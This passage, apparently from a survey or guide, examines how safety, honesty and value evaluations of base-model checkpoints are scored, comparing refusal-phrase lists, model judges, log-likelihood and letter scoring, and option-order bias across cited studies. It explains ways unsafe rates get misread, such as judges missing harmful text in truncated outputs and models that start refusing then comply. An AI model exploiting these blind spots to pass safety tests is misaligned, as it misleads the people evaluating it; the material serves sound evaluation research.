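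Luan and colleagues added "Problem:" to the strings that end generation, so the program cuts the text off as soon as the model starts another problem. A safety tester can do the same with whatever label introduces each request. But if the model writes the label immediately, the response is empty, and most judges will rate it safe because it contains nothing harmful.

Length limits can also affect the score. Zhao and colleagues allowed 512 tokens, but their midtrained models had learned to reason before answering by training on records that averaged about 540 to 580 tokens, including the prompt. The limit may well have cut some replies short, and a reply cut off during the reasoning may not have reached the harmful part.

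*Evaluation and Restoration* shows how much the scoring of missing answers can change a model's unsafe rate. VibeThinker-3B, a post-trained reasoning model, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the prompts in AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests. Of those answers, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting every missing answer as safe would have lowered the rate to 11.7%.

That study's judge could also miss harmful text in the middle of a long, rambling continuation, because the program passed the judge only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of any output longer than 6,000.

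### Judges

The simplest judge is a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As a language model". A response that contains any of them counts as a refusal. This method takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same response, but it ignores the rest of the response.

Most recent studies use a language model as the judge, with a written definition of harm. These definitions differ, which matters more for base checkpoints than for assistants. Suppose the checkpoint responds to the phishing request with a newspaper paragraph on why such emails fool people. The main judge prompt of Zhao and colleagues counts a response as harmful only if it gives real help with the request, so this paragraph is safe, as is any vague response. The prompt that Li and colleagues used for their post-trained models also counts vague or partial help, and any discussion of the topic without a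 firm refusal, so the same paragraph is unsafe under their definition.

For Olmo 3, the two judges differed considerably on the same SORRY-Bench replies. The general-purpose judge labelled 39.0% of the base model's replies unsafe, compared with 3.9% of the final Instruct model's. The benchmark's judge labelled 55.4% of the base model's replies as fulfilling the request, compared with 24.1% of the Instruct model's. After post-training, the rate of unsafe replies was therefore ten times lower, while the rate of fulfilled requests was only 2.3 times lower.

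Zhao and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, by having three other models label 500 of the same responses. The others agreed with it 97.8% to 98.2% of the time. All four used the same written definitions, so the test shows that capable models apply them similarly, but not whether the definitions suit text from a base model.

Smaller classifiers may struggle with text from base models. Li and colleagues compared three safety classifiers on a set of responses that included continuations written by a 72-billion-parameter base model. One caught 91.3% of the unsafe responses, and the other two each caught about 70%.

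### Four outcomes in one rate

After a harmful request, a base checkpoint can refuse, comply, write something readable but harmless and irrelevant, or write something incoherent. The judges described above differ in how they classify these outcomes.

| What the checkpoint writes | Refusal phrases | "Does it comply?" | "Answer or refusal?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Refused | Safe | Refusal |
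| Harmful compliance | Not refused | Unsafe | Answer |
| Harmless irrelevance | Not refused | Safe | Neither label fits |
| Incoherence | Not refused | Safe | Neither label fits |

The last column is for a second judge prompt that Zhao and colleagues used for three of their nine safety benchmarks. It defines a refusal as an explicit refusal that gives no harmful information, and an answer as the content the request asked for. A page of repeated commas fits neither definition, but the judge has to pick one.

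Li and colleagues reported both the share of replies without a refusal phrase and the share that a judge found harmful, because small models may write unrelated or incoherent text, or may apologize and then comply. Their ordinary post-trained model did both. Under one set of adversarial prompts, 89.93% of its replies had no refusal phrase but only 21.19% were harmful, so at least 68% were neither refusals nor harmful. Under another set, 33.93% had no refusal phrase and 35.70% were harmful, so some replies contained a refusal phrase but complied anyway.

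Merging the outcomes is most misleading when a tester follows one model through training. In an invented example, a tester draws 100 continuations from an early checkpoint and 100 from a late one.

| Outcome | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherence | 90 | 40 |
| Harmless irrelevance | 4 | 24 |
| Refusal | 1 | 6 |
| Harmful compliance | 5 | 30 |
| Harmful share of coherent text | 50% | 50% |

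The unsafe rate rises from 5% to 30%, which looks like an alarming change in the model's dispositions. But the rate is the product of two quantities:

unsafe rate = share of text that is coherent × harmful share of the coherent text

The overall rate of harmful outputs is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 for the early checkpoint and 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 for the late one. The rate rose only because the model produced coherent text more often. Half of that text was harmful at both checkpoints.

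The refusal rate also rose from 1% to 6%. A tester who counted only refusals in the same 200 continuations would report that the model had become much safer.

Dividing by the coherent text is better than dividing by everything, but ten coherent continuations are too few to estimate a share precisely. The early checkpoint may also handle only easy requests, such as a rude joke, while the late one can also write a convincing email, so the two shares would describe different requests. A tester can reduce this problem by comparing only requests that get coherent text from both checkpoints, and by publishing all four counts. Harmless requests in the same scaffold make a useful control. If the checkpoint replies sensibly to only a tenth of them, a 5% rate of harmful replies is not low.

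### How often base models refuse

Base models seem to refuse harmful requests, sometimes often. On SimpleSafetyTests, the Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters had attack success rates of 15%, 19% and 8% before Zhao and colleagues did any safety training. The judge had to choose between "answer" and "refusal", so taken literally, these rates mean that the models refused 85%, 81% and 92% of the requests.

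Some of those refusals are probably real. Midtraining data can contain assistants declining requests, and web text contains plenty of quoted chatbot replies, so a base model may well predict a stock apology after a harmful request addressed to a safe assistant. This fits the idea that the score is a forecast of a character's behaviour. The refusal may therefore disappear when the scaffold no longer mentions an assistant.

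But the smallest model often answered poorly in this set-up. It was right 5% of the time on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On HellaSwag it chose the right ending 23.7% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among the four options. It solved 67.3% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, so it could write sensible text on some tasks. Even so, some of the 85% may be irrelevant or broken text that the judge had no label for.

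The three models also show that merging the outcomes can make a trend unclear. The figures below are percentages, and each average covers seven benchmarks, excluding BeaverTails.

| Base model | Utility, average | Attack success, average | AdvBench | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.8 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.6 | 34.1 | 10.7 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 25.4 | 8.0 | 23.0 |

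AdvBench and BeaverTails both contain direct harmful requests, and both were scored with the same judge prompt. Yet as the models grow, harmful replies become much less common on AdvBench and more common on BeaverTails. The rise on BeaverTails could simply be due to larger models writing more coherent replies, and the drop on AdvBench could be due to their having learned more stock refusals. Confirming either explanation would require separate counts of the four outcomes.

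The effect of safety midtraining is easier to interpret. It reduced average attack success to 8.4%, 6.6% and 4.9%, while average utility rose to 58.6%, 73.1% and 77.1%. A loss of coherence could explain the lower attack success but is unlikely to explain the higher utility. The models answered better and still gave fewer harmful answers, which is good evidence that something other than competence changed, even allowing for their practice with the format.

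In the Olmo 3 comparison, some models became less safe than the base model. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without the usual assistant training first. The version trained on general tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 39.0% for the base model, and the benchmark's judge found that it fulfilled 89.0% of requests. This may be because it learned to answer requests reliably without learning to refuse any. However, the version trained on following instructions had an unsafe rate of only 10.3%, so better answering can't be the whole explanation.

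### Adding up refusal openings

Some testers use a hybrid of the two scoring methods. They list common ways to begin a refusal, compute the probability of each one after the request, and add them up:

P(refusal opening | x) = P(o₁ | x) + P(o₂ | x) + … + P(oₖ | x)

Here x is the prompt and o₁ to oₖ are the listed openings. No opening on the list may be the start of another. If the list has both "I'm sorry" and "I'm sorry, but", the sum counts some continuations twice.

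Suppose that after the phishing request a checkpoint gives "I can't" a probability of 0.02, "I'm sorry" 0.03 and "No" 0.01, for a sum of 0.06. Like other log-likelihood scores, the sum requires no judge and no samples, and pooling many refusals partly solves the problem of competing wordings. The sum can also detect refusals long before they become common. If it is 0.001, a tester who samples 300 continuations has about a 74% chance of seeing no refusal, but a rise in the sum from 0.001 to 0.002 would be clear.

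For a base checkpoint, though, an opening is weak evidence of what follows. A phishing email can begin with "I'm sorry to inform you that your account has been suspended", and its first two words would count as a refusal. "No" might be the start of "No. 2", the next item on a worksheet. The summed probability of the listed refusal openings also misses refusals that begin with unlisted words, such as "That would be fraud". A low sum doesn't imply compliance, because the remaining probability covers harmful replies, irrelevant ones and nonsense.

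A model that begins with a real refusal may still go on to produce harmful content. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding assistant on harmful examples, then gave it 110 harmful requests and grouped them by the initial probability of a refusal. The model began to refuse and then produced harmful content for 52 of the 68 requests where that probability was between 0.6 and 0.9, and for 22 of the 32 where it was above 0.9.

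Tian and colleagues had just trained this model to comply, so the pattern is probably more extreme than in an ordinary base checkpoint. Testers can check for this pattern by generating full continuations for the requests with the highest sums and counting how many remain refusals throughout.

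## What the two scores measure and where they disagree

To treat a log-likelihood score as a measure of safety, a tester needs an argument that connects the probabilities of the listed answers to behaviour. Testers rarely spell it out, but it has three premises:

1. A base model gives every possible continuation of a prompt a probability.
2. Comparing the probabilities of a safe answer and an unsafe one reveals which way the model leans.
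3. This leaning predicts what the model would write.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true by construction, but the second is true only in a narrow sense. The comparison shows which of two particular strings the model favors, and, as the phishing item showed, their length and wording can decide the result. The result can also depend on how the tester poses the question. In *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025), the base model Gemma-2-2B gave "fruit" as its most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of", but preferred "No" when the prompt asked whether olives are fruit.

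Rodriguez and colleagues measured this gap across many pairs, such as "bee" and "insect". The model's log-odds of producing the category had a correlation of 0.76 with its log-odds of endorsing the category. The correlation was only 0.55 among the true pairs and 0.45 among the false ones, so much of the overall figure came from the difference between true and false pairs. A checkpoint could likewise predict that the assistant in the sales-report story will lie, but still favour the letter for the honest answer in a quiz about the same story.

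The third premise is the weak one. Suppose a checkpoint gives the listed refusal to the phishing request ten times the probability of the listed compliant reply, but the two together have a probability of only 0.1%. The checkpoint clearly passes the item, with a margin of +2.3. Yet the refusal has a probability of 0.091% and the compliant reply 0.009%, and the remaining 99.9% of the probability could go to almost any other replies. The table shows the expected counts for two imaginary checkpoints that fit this description.

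| Out of 10,000 sampled continuations | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The listed refusal | 9 | 9 |
| The listed compliant reply | 1 | 1 |
| Refusals in other words | 6,000 | 200 |
| Harmful replies in other words | 500 | 6,000 |
| Anything else | 3,490 | 3,790 |

Log-likelihood scoring gives both checkpoints the same result, although the first mostly refuses and the second mostly complies. In symbols, if m is the answer mass, s is the refusal's share of it and r is the refusal rate in all other continuations, then:

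refusal rate = m × s + (1 − m) × r

With m at 0.001, the first term adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. The tester has measured s, but the refusal rate depends almost entirely on r and could be anywhere from 0.09% to 99.99%.

The listed answers may be representative of their kinds. Training that makes one refusal more probable probably makes many others more probable too, so s and r should rise together. This is a plausible assumption about how models generalise, and a tester can check it by scoring several differently worded refusals and compliant replies. If the margin changes sign from one pair to the next, the original pair was a poor guide.

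A higher answer mass helps less than it seems to. In letter scoring, the letters often hold most of the probability, so the score predicts what the model would write next. But the model would write a letter, and the developer wants to know what it would write without options to choose from.

### Evidence for using probabilities

Writing a good answer takes skills that may be unrelated to the property being tested. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took this idea from developmental psychology. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the name, so a test that required speech would miss what they know.

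Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to complete a pattern of digits, either by writing the answer or by giving it a higher log-probability than the listed alternatives. The models were more accurate at choosing the answer than at writing it, and in every model family except Pythia, this gap was smaller for larger models. Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B on this task. Early in training, accuracy rose faster for choosing than for writing. An early checkpoint that can't write the right answer may therefore already give it a higher log-probability than the wrong ones.

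This is good evidence about a model's abilities, but not about its dispositions. Hu and Frank point out that a model can assign different probabilities to two answers without the difference ever appearing in samples, because both answers are improbable. Sampling can therefore miss a model's ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one. But when an evaluation tests whether the model refuses harmful requests, refusals too improbable to turn up in samples show that it almost never refuses, which is what the evaluation is meant to find out.

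Their second task has a real example of low answer mass. In one of its trick questions, the model has to work out the price of a coat that is $10 cheaper than a chair, given that buying both costs $13. The intuitive answer is $3 and the correct one is $1.50. The smaller models assigned slightly more probability to the correct answer than to the intuitive one, which counted as success, but they assigned much more to answers that were neither. A tester who saw only the comparison between the two answers might have credited the models with careful reasoning.

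The best evidence for using probabilities to track a model through training comes from Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*. They were looking for a substitute for free generation that takes less compute, and tested two on intermediate checkpoints of eight base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. One was cloze scoring, which compares the correct answer with wrong ones, and the other was the log-likelihood of the correct answer alone. The table shows each one's correlation with the generation score during training, averaged over the models.

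| Benchmark | Correct answer against wrong ones | Correct answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.87 | −0.58 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| HumanEvalPack (programming) | 0.86 | −0.19 |

Cloze scoring did well on all four benchmarks, and on programming it cut the average running time from 115 minutes to less than one. The log-likelihood of the correct answer alone was much less reliable, and on TriviaQA it fell as the models got better at writing the correct answers. A tester who tracks only the probability of a refusal, without comparing it with that of an unsafe answer, could be misled in the same way.

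The high correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two scores that rise during training will correlate. When Hangya and colleagues replaced the cloze version of TriviaQA with MMLU, which has entirely different questions, the correlation with written TriviaQA answers was still 0.85. General improvement could explain most of that correlation. Honesty and refusal may not improve steadily with training, so cloze scores might track them less well. Hangya and colleagues did not include safety tests because they considered the models too small.

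In their multilingual study of sycophancy, Shah and colleagues apply the case for probabilities to safety, using fixed replies to separate a model's alignment from its fluency. They report that some models agree with harmful prompts more than 70% of the time in languages nearly absent from assistant training. But this figure comes from comparing the probabilities of two fixed replies, so we don't know what the models would have written in, for example, Khmer.

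Log-likelihood scores also aren't fully separate from fluency, because a model that has learned little Khmer estimates poorly which of two Khmer sentences is more likely. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap between these languages and well-covered ones was 18.2 percentage points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models have no extra protection on safety-critical topics. A gap that varies so little by topic could also come from something largely unrelated to safety, such as how the tokenizer splits the two replies. The method applies to base checkpoints, but the percentages don't, because all six models were post-trained.

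### Evidence for reading what the model writes

In 2024 several groups compared the two methods on the same questions. *Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) is still useful here because it tested base models alongside tuned versions, though the models are now old. Lyu and colleagues gave each model a question with its options, then took its answer from the probabilities of the letters, the probabilities of the full options, and the text it wrote. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each probability method picked the same option as the written answer, with the base model first and the tuned version second.

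| Model | MMLU, letters | MMLU, full options | TruthfulQA, letters | TruthfulQA, full options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.3 / 81.4 | 26.5 / 53.9 | 26.4 / 82.9 | 24.7 / 26.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1 / 76.2 | 49.5 / 67.0 | 63.2 / 76.0 | 28.2 / 28.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.4 / 84.5 | 62.6 / 71.6 | 64.5 / 78.1 | 26.4 / 59.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5 / 39.2 | 64.9 / 56.1 | 38.2 / 47.9 | 25.4 / 32.5 |

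Two unrelated methods would agree on about 25% of four-option questions, so the full-option scores on MMLU gave almost no information about what the base Llama 2 7B would write. Tuning usually raised agreement between the scores and the written answers, but lowered it for Mistral on MMLU. Some of the disagreement in base models may come from written answers that didn't clearly pick an option.

The two methods also gave different truthfulness scores, and which score was higher varied by model. On TruthfulQA, the base Llama 2 7B was right 43.1% of the time when scored on its letter choices and 21.3% when scored on its written answers. The tuned 70B version scored 35.8% and 55.6%, respectively. A single correction factor therefore couldn't convert one score into the other.

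Letter scoring and written answers can disagree even though both come from the same probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the written answer starts with the letter that letter scoring would pick, unless some other token is more probable than all the letters. In the sales-report item, A had a probability of 0.31 and B had 0.27. If a line break had more than 0.31 of the remaining 0.42, the model would start with a line break, and what came next could favour either answer.

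For assistants, the other token is often the start of a polite preamble or a refusal. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six tuned models 414 questions about public issues, each with the options in ten different orders. The worst case was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, whose most probable letter differed from its written choice 66.2% of the time. Refusals accounted for part of this. The same model refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, but letter scoring still recorded a choice for each one.

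A base checkpoint has learned fewer refusals, so this cause should matter less, but its answers may fail to begin with a letter for other reasons. Wang and colleagues recommend inspecting the written text as well, and *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers of tuned models were also more robust to changes in the prompt. That result depends on the model being able to write a clear answer, so it may not hold for an early base checkpoint.

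The choice of method seems to matter more for weaker models. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods on questions about irony, deceit, humour and other non-literal language. It tested three tuned models and Llama 2 7B, apparently in its base version. Letter scoring was the most accurate method for every model except GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which did slightly better with free generation. Llama 2 did especially badly with free generation and cloze-style scoring. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that, with so many reasonable methods available, researchers can report whichever one gives the result they want.

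Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) improved the grading of written answers in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They show the model only the question, let it write an answer, and have a second model decide whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. They tested this method on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to hard mathematics problems, which a program can check reliably. The table gives each method's agreement with that program, measured by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

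| Method | Agreement with the checking program |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Choosing among listed options | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as right or wrong | 0.43 |
| A 671-billion-parameter judge without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| A 1.7-billion-parameter judge with the reference answer | 0.97 |

Cloze scores were almost unrelated to whether the model could solve a given problem. Chandak and colleagues suggest that this may be because recent models reason in writing before answering, while scoring a fixed answer skips that step. An early base checkpoint reasons much less, so the gap might be smaller, though nobody has shown this.

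These results are compatible with those of Hangya and colleagues. Cloze scoring can track a model's average progress in mathematics but predict very poorly which problems it will solve. So in a safety test, a rising average margin may be informative even though the margin on the phishing item doesn't predict what the model will write about phishing.

Answer matching needs questions with one correct answer. It could work for a test of hazardous knowledge, but it doesn't suit a request for a phishing email, which has no reference answer. Even for exam questions, Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of the items they reviewed, because many made sense only with the answer options shown.

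### Guessing from the options

Putting the options in the prompt also lets a model work out the answer without using the question. To measure this, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 83% on a revised version of TruthfulQA with two options per question, where guessing gives 50%. On MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options, the fine-tuned model scored 41%, where guessing gives 10%.

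The fine-tuned model was trained on similar questions, so these figures show how many clues the options contain, not how many an ordinary checkpoint uses. Safety tests may still have the same problem, particularly if a language model wrote the options. For example, the aligned action might always sound a little more considerate or be a little longer. A checkpoint that picks it without needing the scenario does have a leaning, but perhaps only towards considerate-sounding sentences. Scoring the options with the scenario removed would show whether the checkpoint still picks the aligned action.

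*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) handles this problem the most carefully of any safety research on models without post-training. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether removing text on dual-use biology from the training data would prevent them from learning about it. The models are base checkpoints from the end of midtraining. They were trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining, which included instruction data.

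The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option biology questions used as a harmless proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Always picking the longest option gives 46% accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues gave the options without the questions to three other models, which chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, and removing those left a "robust" set of 868.

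| Training data | All questions | Questions guessable from the options | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weaker filter in midtraining | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The strongly filtered model scores 15 points above chance across all questions, so it seems to know a fair amount of dangerous biology, but it scores less than 10 points above chance on the robust questions. Filtering lowered accuracy most on the guessable questions, by 24 points, which suggests that some of the guessing depended on biology. A model that knows some virology can often tell which of four statements about viruses is true without seeing the question. By removing the guessable questions, O'Brien and colleagues probably excluded some real knowledge from the score along with the guessing tricks.

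They also made a cloze version, which avoids the problem by never showing the options. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "Both A and C" as an answer, and scored the remaining 1,076 by length-normalised log-probability. The filtered models performed at chance on this version.

Using both multiple-choice and cloze questions changed the conclusions. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a later round of training that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful topics. Circuit breaking looked slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering on the cloze questions. An attack that altered the filtered models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores but not their cloze scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions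 and didn't recover any knowledge of biology.

Filtering could also have lowered the score by removing practice with the multiple-choice format along with the biology. To check, the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by only about 2 points on the robust questions, so the filtered model's lower score probably reflected ignorance of the biology.

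Both versions of the test use log-likelihood scoring, so the models never had to explain anything dangerous in writing. This is reasonable for testing knowledge, since a model that can't tell the right answer from three wrong ones is unlikely to write the right one. The same reasoning doesn't apply to refusals, because a model that can recognise a refusal may still comply.

### Honesty, values and bias

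*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) scores its 817 questions in two modes. In the generation mode, the model writes an answer using greedy decoding, and people judge whether it is true. In the multiple-choice mode, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each reference answer separately, without showing it the list, and the score is the true answers' share of the total probability across all the reference answers.

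Most of the models Lin and colleagues tested were base models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. Larger models tended to be less truthful in both free generation and multiple choice. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful in free generation than a model about 60 times smaller, and 12% less truthful in multiple choice than the smallest. Lin and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that the trend didn't come from the human judges or the decoding settings. The inference is sound, because multiple choice uses neither.

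The two modes showed the same trend but otherwise differed. In multiple choice, no model did significantly better than random guessing. In free generation, GPT-3 with the most favourable prompt was truthful on 58% of the questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The generation score counts "No comment" as truthful, and it also gives credit to models too weak to make a claim. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 wrote, "You smash a mirror." The largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Part of the apparent decline in truthfulness therefore came from larger models being better able to make a claim at all.

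Measurements of a model's values vary with the response format, even among strong, tuned models. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, asked eleven tuned models to rate, from 1 to 5, government actions that restricted a right, such as freedom of movement during a disaster. They computed each rating from the probabilities of the five digits, or from ten samples when those probabilities weren't available. The models also responded in paragraphs, which GPT-4.1 rated on the same scale. The two sets of ratings were close for Qwen 2.5 72B but far apart for Llama 3.3 70B.

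Samway and colleagues also asked four people to rate 20 of the scenarios. No model differed significantly from these people on the rating scale, but nine of the eleven did in their written answers, and most of those nine were more willing to accept restrictions. With so few people and scenarios, this result is only suggestive. The grading is also somewhat uncertain, since two human graders gave the same score to only 56% of the paragraphs they checked, though they were within one point on 95%. Even so, a developer who used only the rating scale would not have seen this difference.

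Sampled answers don't necessarily predict behaviour either. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked models questions from the World Values Survey and scored the answers by letter probabilities, by the probability of the full option, and by sampled text. They then asked the models to rate actions in everyday scenarios. For instance, a model that considers family very important should prefer preparing a room for elderly in-laws to finding them a nearby care home. Survey answers correlated only weakly with these ratings. Asking a model about a value is a different test from presenting a situation that involves it, whatever the scoring method. Rating an action also takes some ability to follow instructions, so it would be better to have a base checkpoint continue the scenario.

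Shen and colleagues also show how easily a few samples can miss a minority answer. If one of two options has a 10% probability, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 reduces it to about 4%, and five samples then miss that answer 81% of the time. At a temperature of 1, they would miss it 59% of the time. Log-likelihood scoring would record the 10% exactly if the tester had thought to list that answer, which is an advantage for rare but serious behaviour.

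Log-likelihood scores often vary less than scores from free generation, but a stable score can still be uninformative. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested the tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions after telling it that it was, for example, a woman, a refugee or a Hispanic person. The average standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.013 with log-likelihood scoring and 0.020 with generation, and neither method showed much sign of bias.

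Sorokovikova and colleagues then had four other tuned models advise job applicants on what salary to ask for. The suggested salaries differed significantly in 27.8% of the comparisons between applicants of different sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Neither way of scoring the exam had revealed the bias that appeared when models gave advice. An equivalent test for a base checkpoint would have it continue a conversation about salaries, with only the description of the applicant varied.

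### What each score answers

Only free generation estimates how often a checkpoint would refuse or lie, and the estimate applies only to the chosen scaffold, decoding rule and judge. Cloze scoring is better for testing whether some training data made honest replies more probable relative to dishonest ones, especially before the model can write clearly. Letter scoring suits questions of knowledge, if the checkpoint can answer with option letters and the options don't reveal the answer.

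The methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong. The second imaginary checkpoint can pass the phishing item because it assigns that specific refusal ten times the probability of that specific compliant reply, and still help with the phishing in 60% of its samples.

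## How wording and option order change the score

A tester can get different scores from the same checkpoint, even with a single scoring method, by rewording the prompt or otherwise changing it without changing its meaning. Four parts of the prompt matter most, and some scoring methods are more sensitive to them than others.

| Does the score depend on... | Letter scoring | Cloze scoring | Free generation |
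|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction? | Yes | Yes, if there is an instruction | Yes |
| Punctuation and spacing? | Yes, including the space before the letter | Yes | Yes |
| Order and labels of the options? | Yes | No | Only if the prompt lists options |
| Choice of worked examples? | Yes, including which letters are correct in them | Yes | Yes, including the attitude of the replies |

Cloze scoring is immune to option order because, as Gu and colleagues point out, the model processes each answer separately.

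### Punctuation and spacing

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) published the best-known measurements of formatting effects in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They tested ten random formats on each of 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks, keeping the worked examples fixed and varying only details such as colons, line breaks, capital letters and numbering style. Four of the six models were base models. The gap between the best and worst format had a median of 7.5 accuracy points and reached 76 points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The gap persisted in larger models and when the prompt included more examples.

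In one task that is close to safety testing, the model reads a short passage and has to identify the type of stereotype involved, such as gender or race. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%.

Formatting changes affected accuracy more often when it was scored from written answers than from probabilities. Sclar and colleagues changed one formatting detail at a time. Accuracy moved by at least 5 points in 11% of cases when they compared the probabilities of the valid answers, and in 24% of cases when they checked whether the output began with the right answer. A format change can stop a model from writing any valid answer, which probably explains some of the difference.

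Gu and colleagues found much smaller effects. They tested five base models on three tasks, using an original prompt and three variants that changed the punctuation and the answer label, replaced three of the five worked examples, or did both. For each model and task, the four scores were within 2.8 points of each other. But the prompts were all natural, with carefully chosen examples, and the benchmarks were well known. Sclar and colleagues sampled more formats, including odd ones such as a double colon, on less familiar tasks. Scores on a new safety test could vary as little as in the first study or as much as in the second, and the test's developers won't know which until they try several formats.

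Letter scores also depend on where the tester puts the space before the answer letter. The tester can end the prompt with "Answer: " and score "A", or end it with "Answer:" and score " A", a single token that includes the space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared these options on 15 models, including base models. Scoring the space and letter together raised every model's accuracy on MMLU, by up to 2.5 points, and changed which model ranked first. On HellaSwag, it raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B by more than 11 points.

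This is probably because a prompt ending with a separate space is unusual for a model whose tokenizer normally attaches spaces to the next word. The extra space that Gu and colleagues put before each letter in the list of options may matter less. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.9% without those spaces and 63.3% with them.

### First-option bias

Option order has a large effect on letter scores. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on three benchmarks. In one experiment, they moved the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU question. The table shows the accuracy of three base models in that experiment, with no worked examples in the prompt.

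| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |

A model could favour the first option because it comes first or because its label is "A". To separate these causes, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the labels in one experiment and removed them in another. Shuffling barely reduced the bias, while removing the labels usually reduced it a lot, so most of the bias came from the letters themselves. Some models also favoured certain positions, but irregularly. Worked examples could also change the bias. Llama 30B avoided C with no examples but favoured it with five.

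In a safety evaluation with two options per item, a model that always picks A, regardless of the options' content, scores 100% if the safe option is always A, 50% if it is A in half the items, and 0% if it is never A.

Most models are only partly biased. Suppose that the margin between the two letters is the sum of a leaning d towards the safe content and a bias b towards the letter A:

margin with the safe option as A = d + b

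margin with the safe option as B = d − b

Zheng and colleagues make essentially the same assumption. They treat a letter's probability as the product of a bias toward that letter and a prediction based on the option's content, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum.

In the sales-report item, the honest reply was A and had a probability of 0.31, against 0.27 for the lie, so the margin was +0.14. Suppose the tester swaps the options, and the lie now gets 0.33 as A while the honest reply gets 0.25 as B. The margin is then −0.28. Averaging the two margins gives d = −0.07, and half their difference gives b = 0.21. The checkpoint leans slightly towards the lie and passed the original item only because the honest reply was listed first.

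Four invented items have leanings of +2.0, +1.0, +0.5 and −0.5. An unbiased model would choose the safe option in the first three.

| Bias towards A | Score, safe option always A | Score, safe option always B | Average of both orders | Items with the same choice in both orders | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 4 of 4 | +0.75 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 25% | 62.5% | 1 of 4 | +0.75 |
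| 3.0 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 of 4 | +0.75 |

Scoring each item in both orders and averaging the results keeps the position of the safe option from affecting the score, but averaging can still hide the model's preference. If the model's bias toward A is stronger than its preference between the safe and unsafe options, it picks A in both orders and the item counts as half safe, whichever option it prefers. With a strong enough bias, every checkpoint scores 50%. A tester can detect this by reporting on how many items the model picks the same option, safe or unsafe, in both orders.

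Averaging the margins before converting them into choices keeps more information, but only if the bias adds the same amount in both orders. Averaging also can't help with a checkpoint that hasn't learned to connect the letters with the options. Such a checkpoint has a d of zero on every item in letter scoring, even if it would strongly predict a lie in a story.

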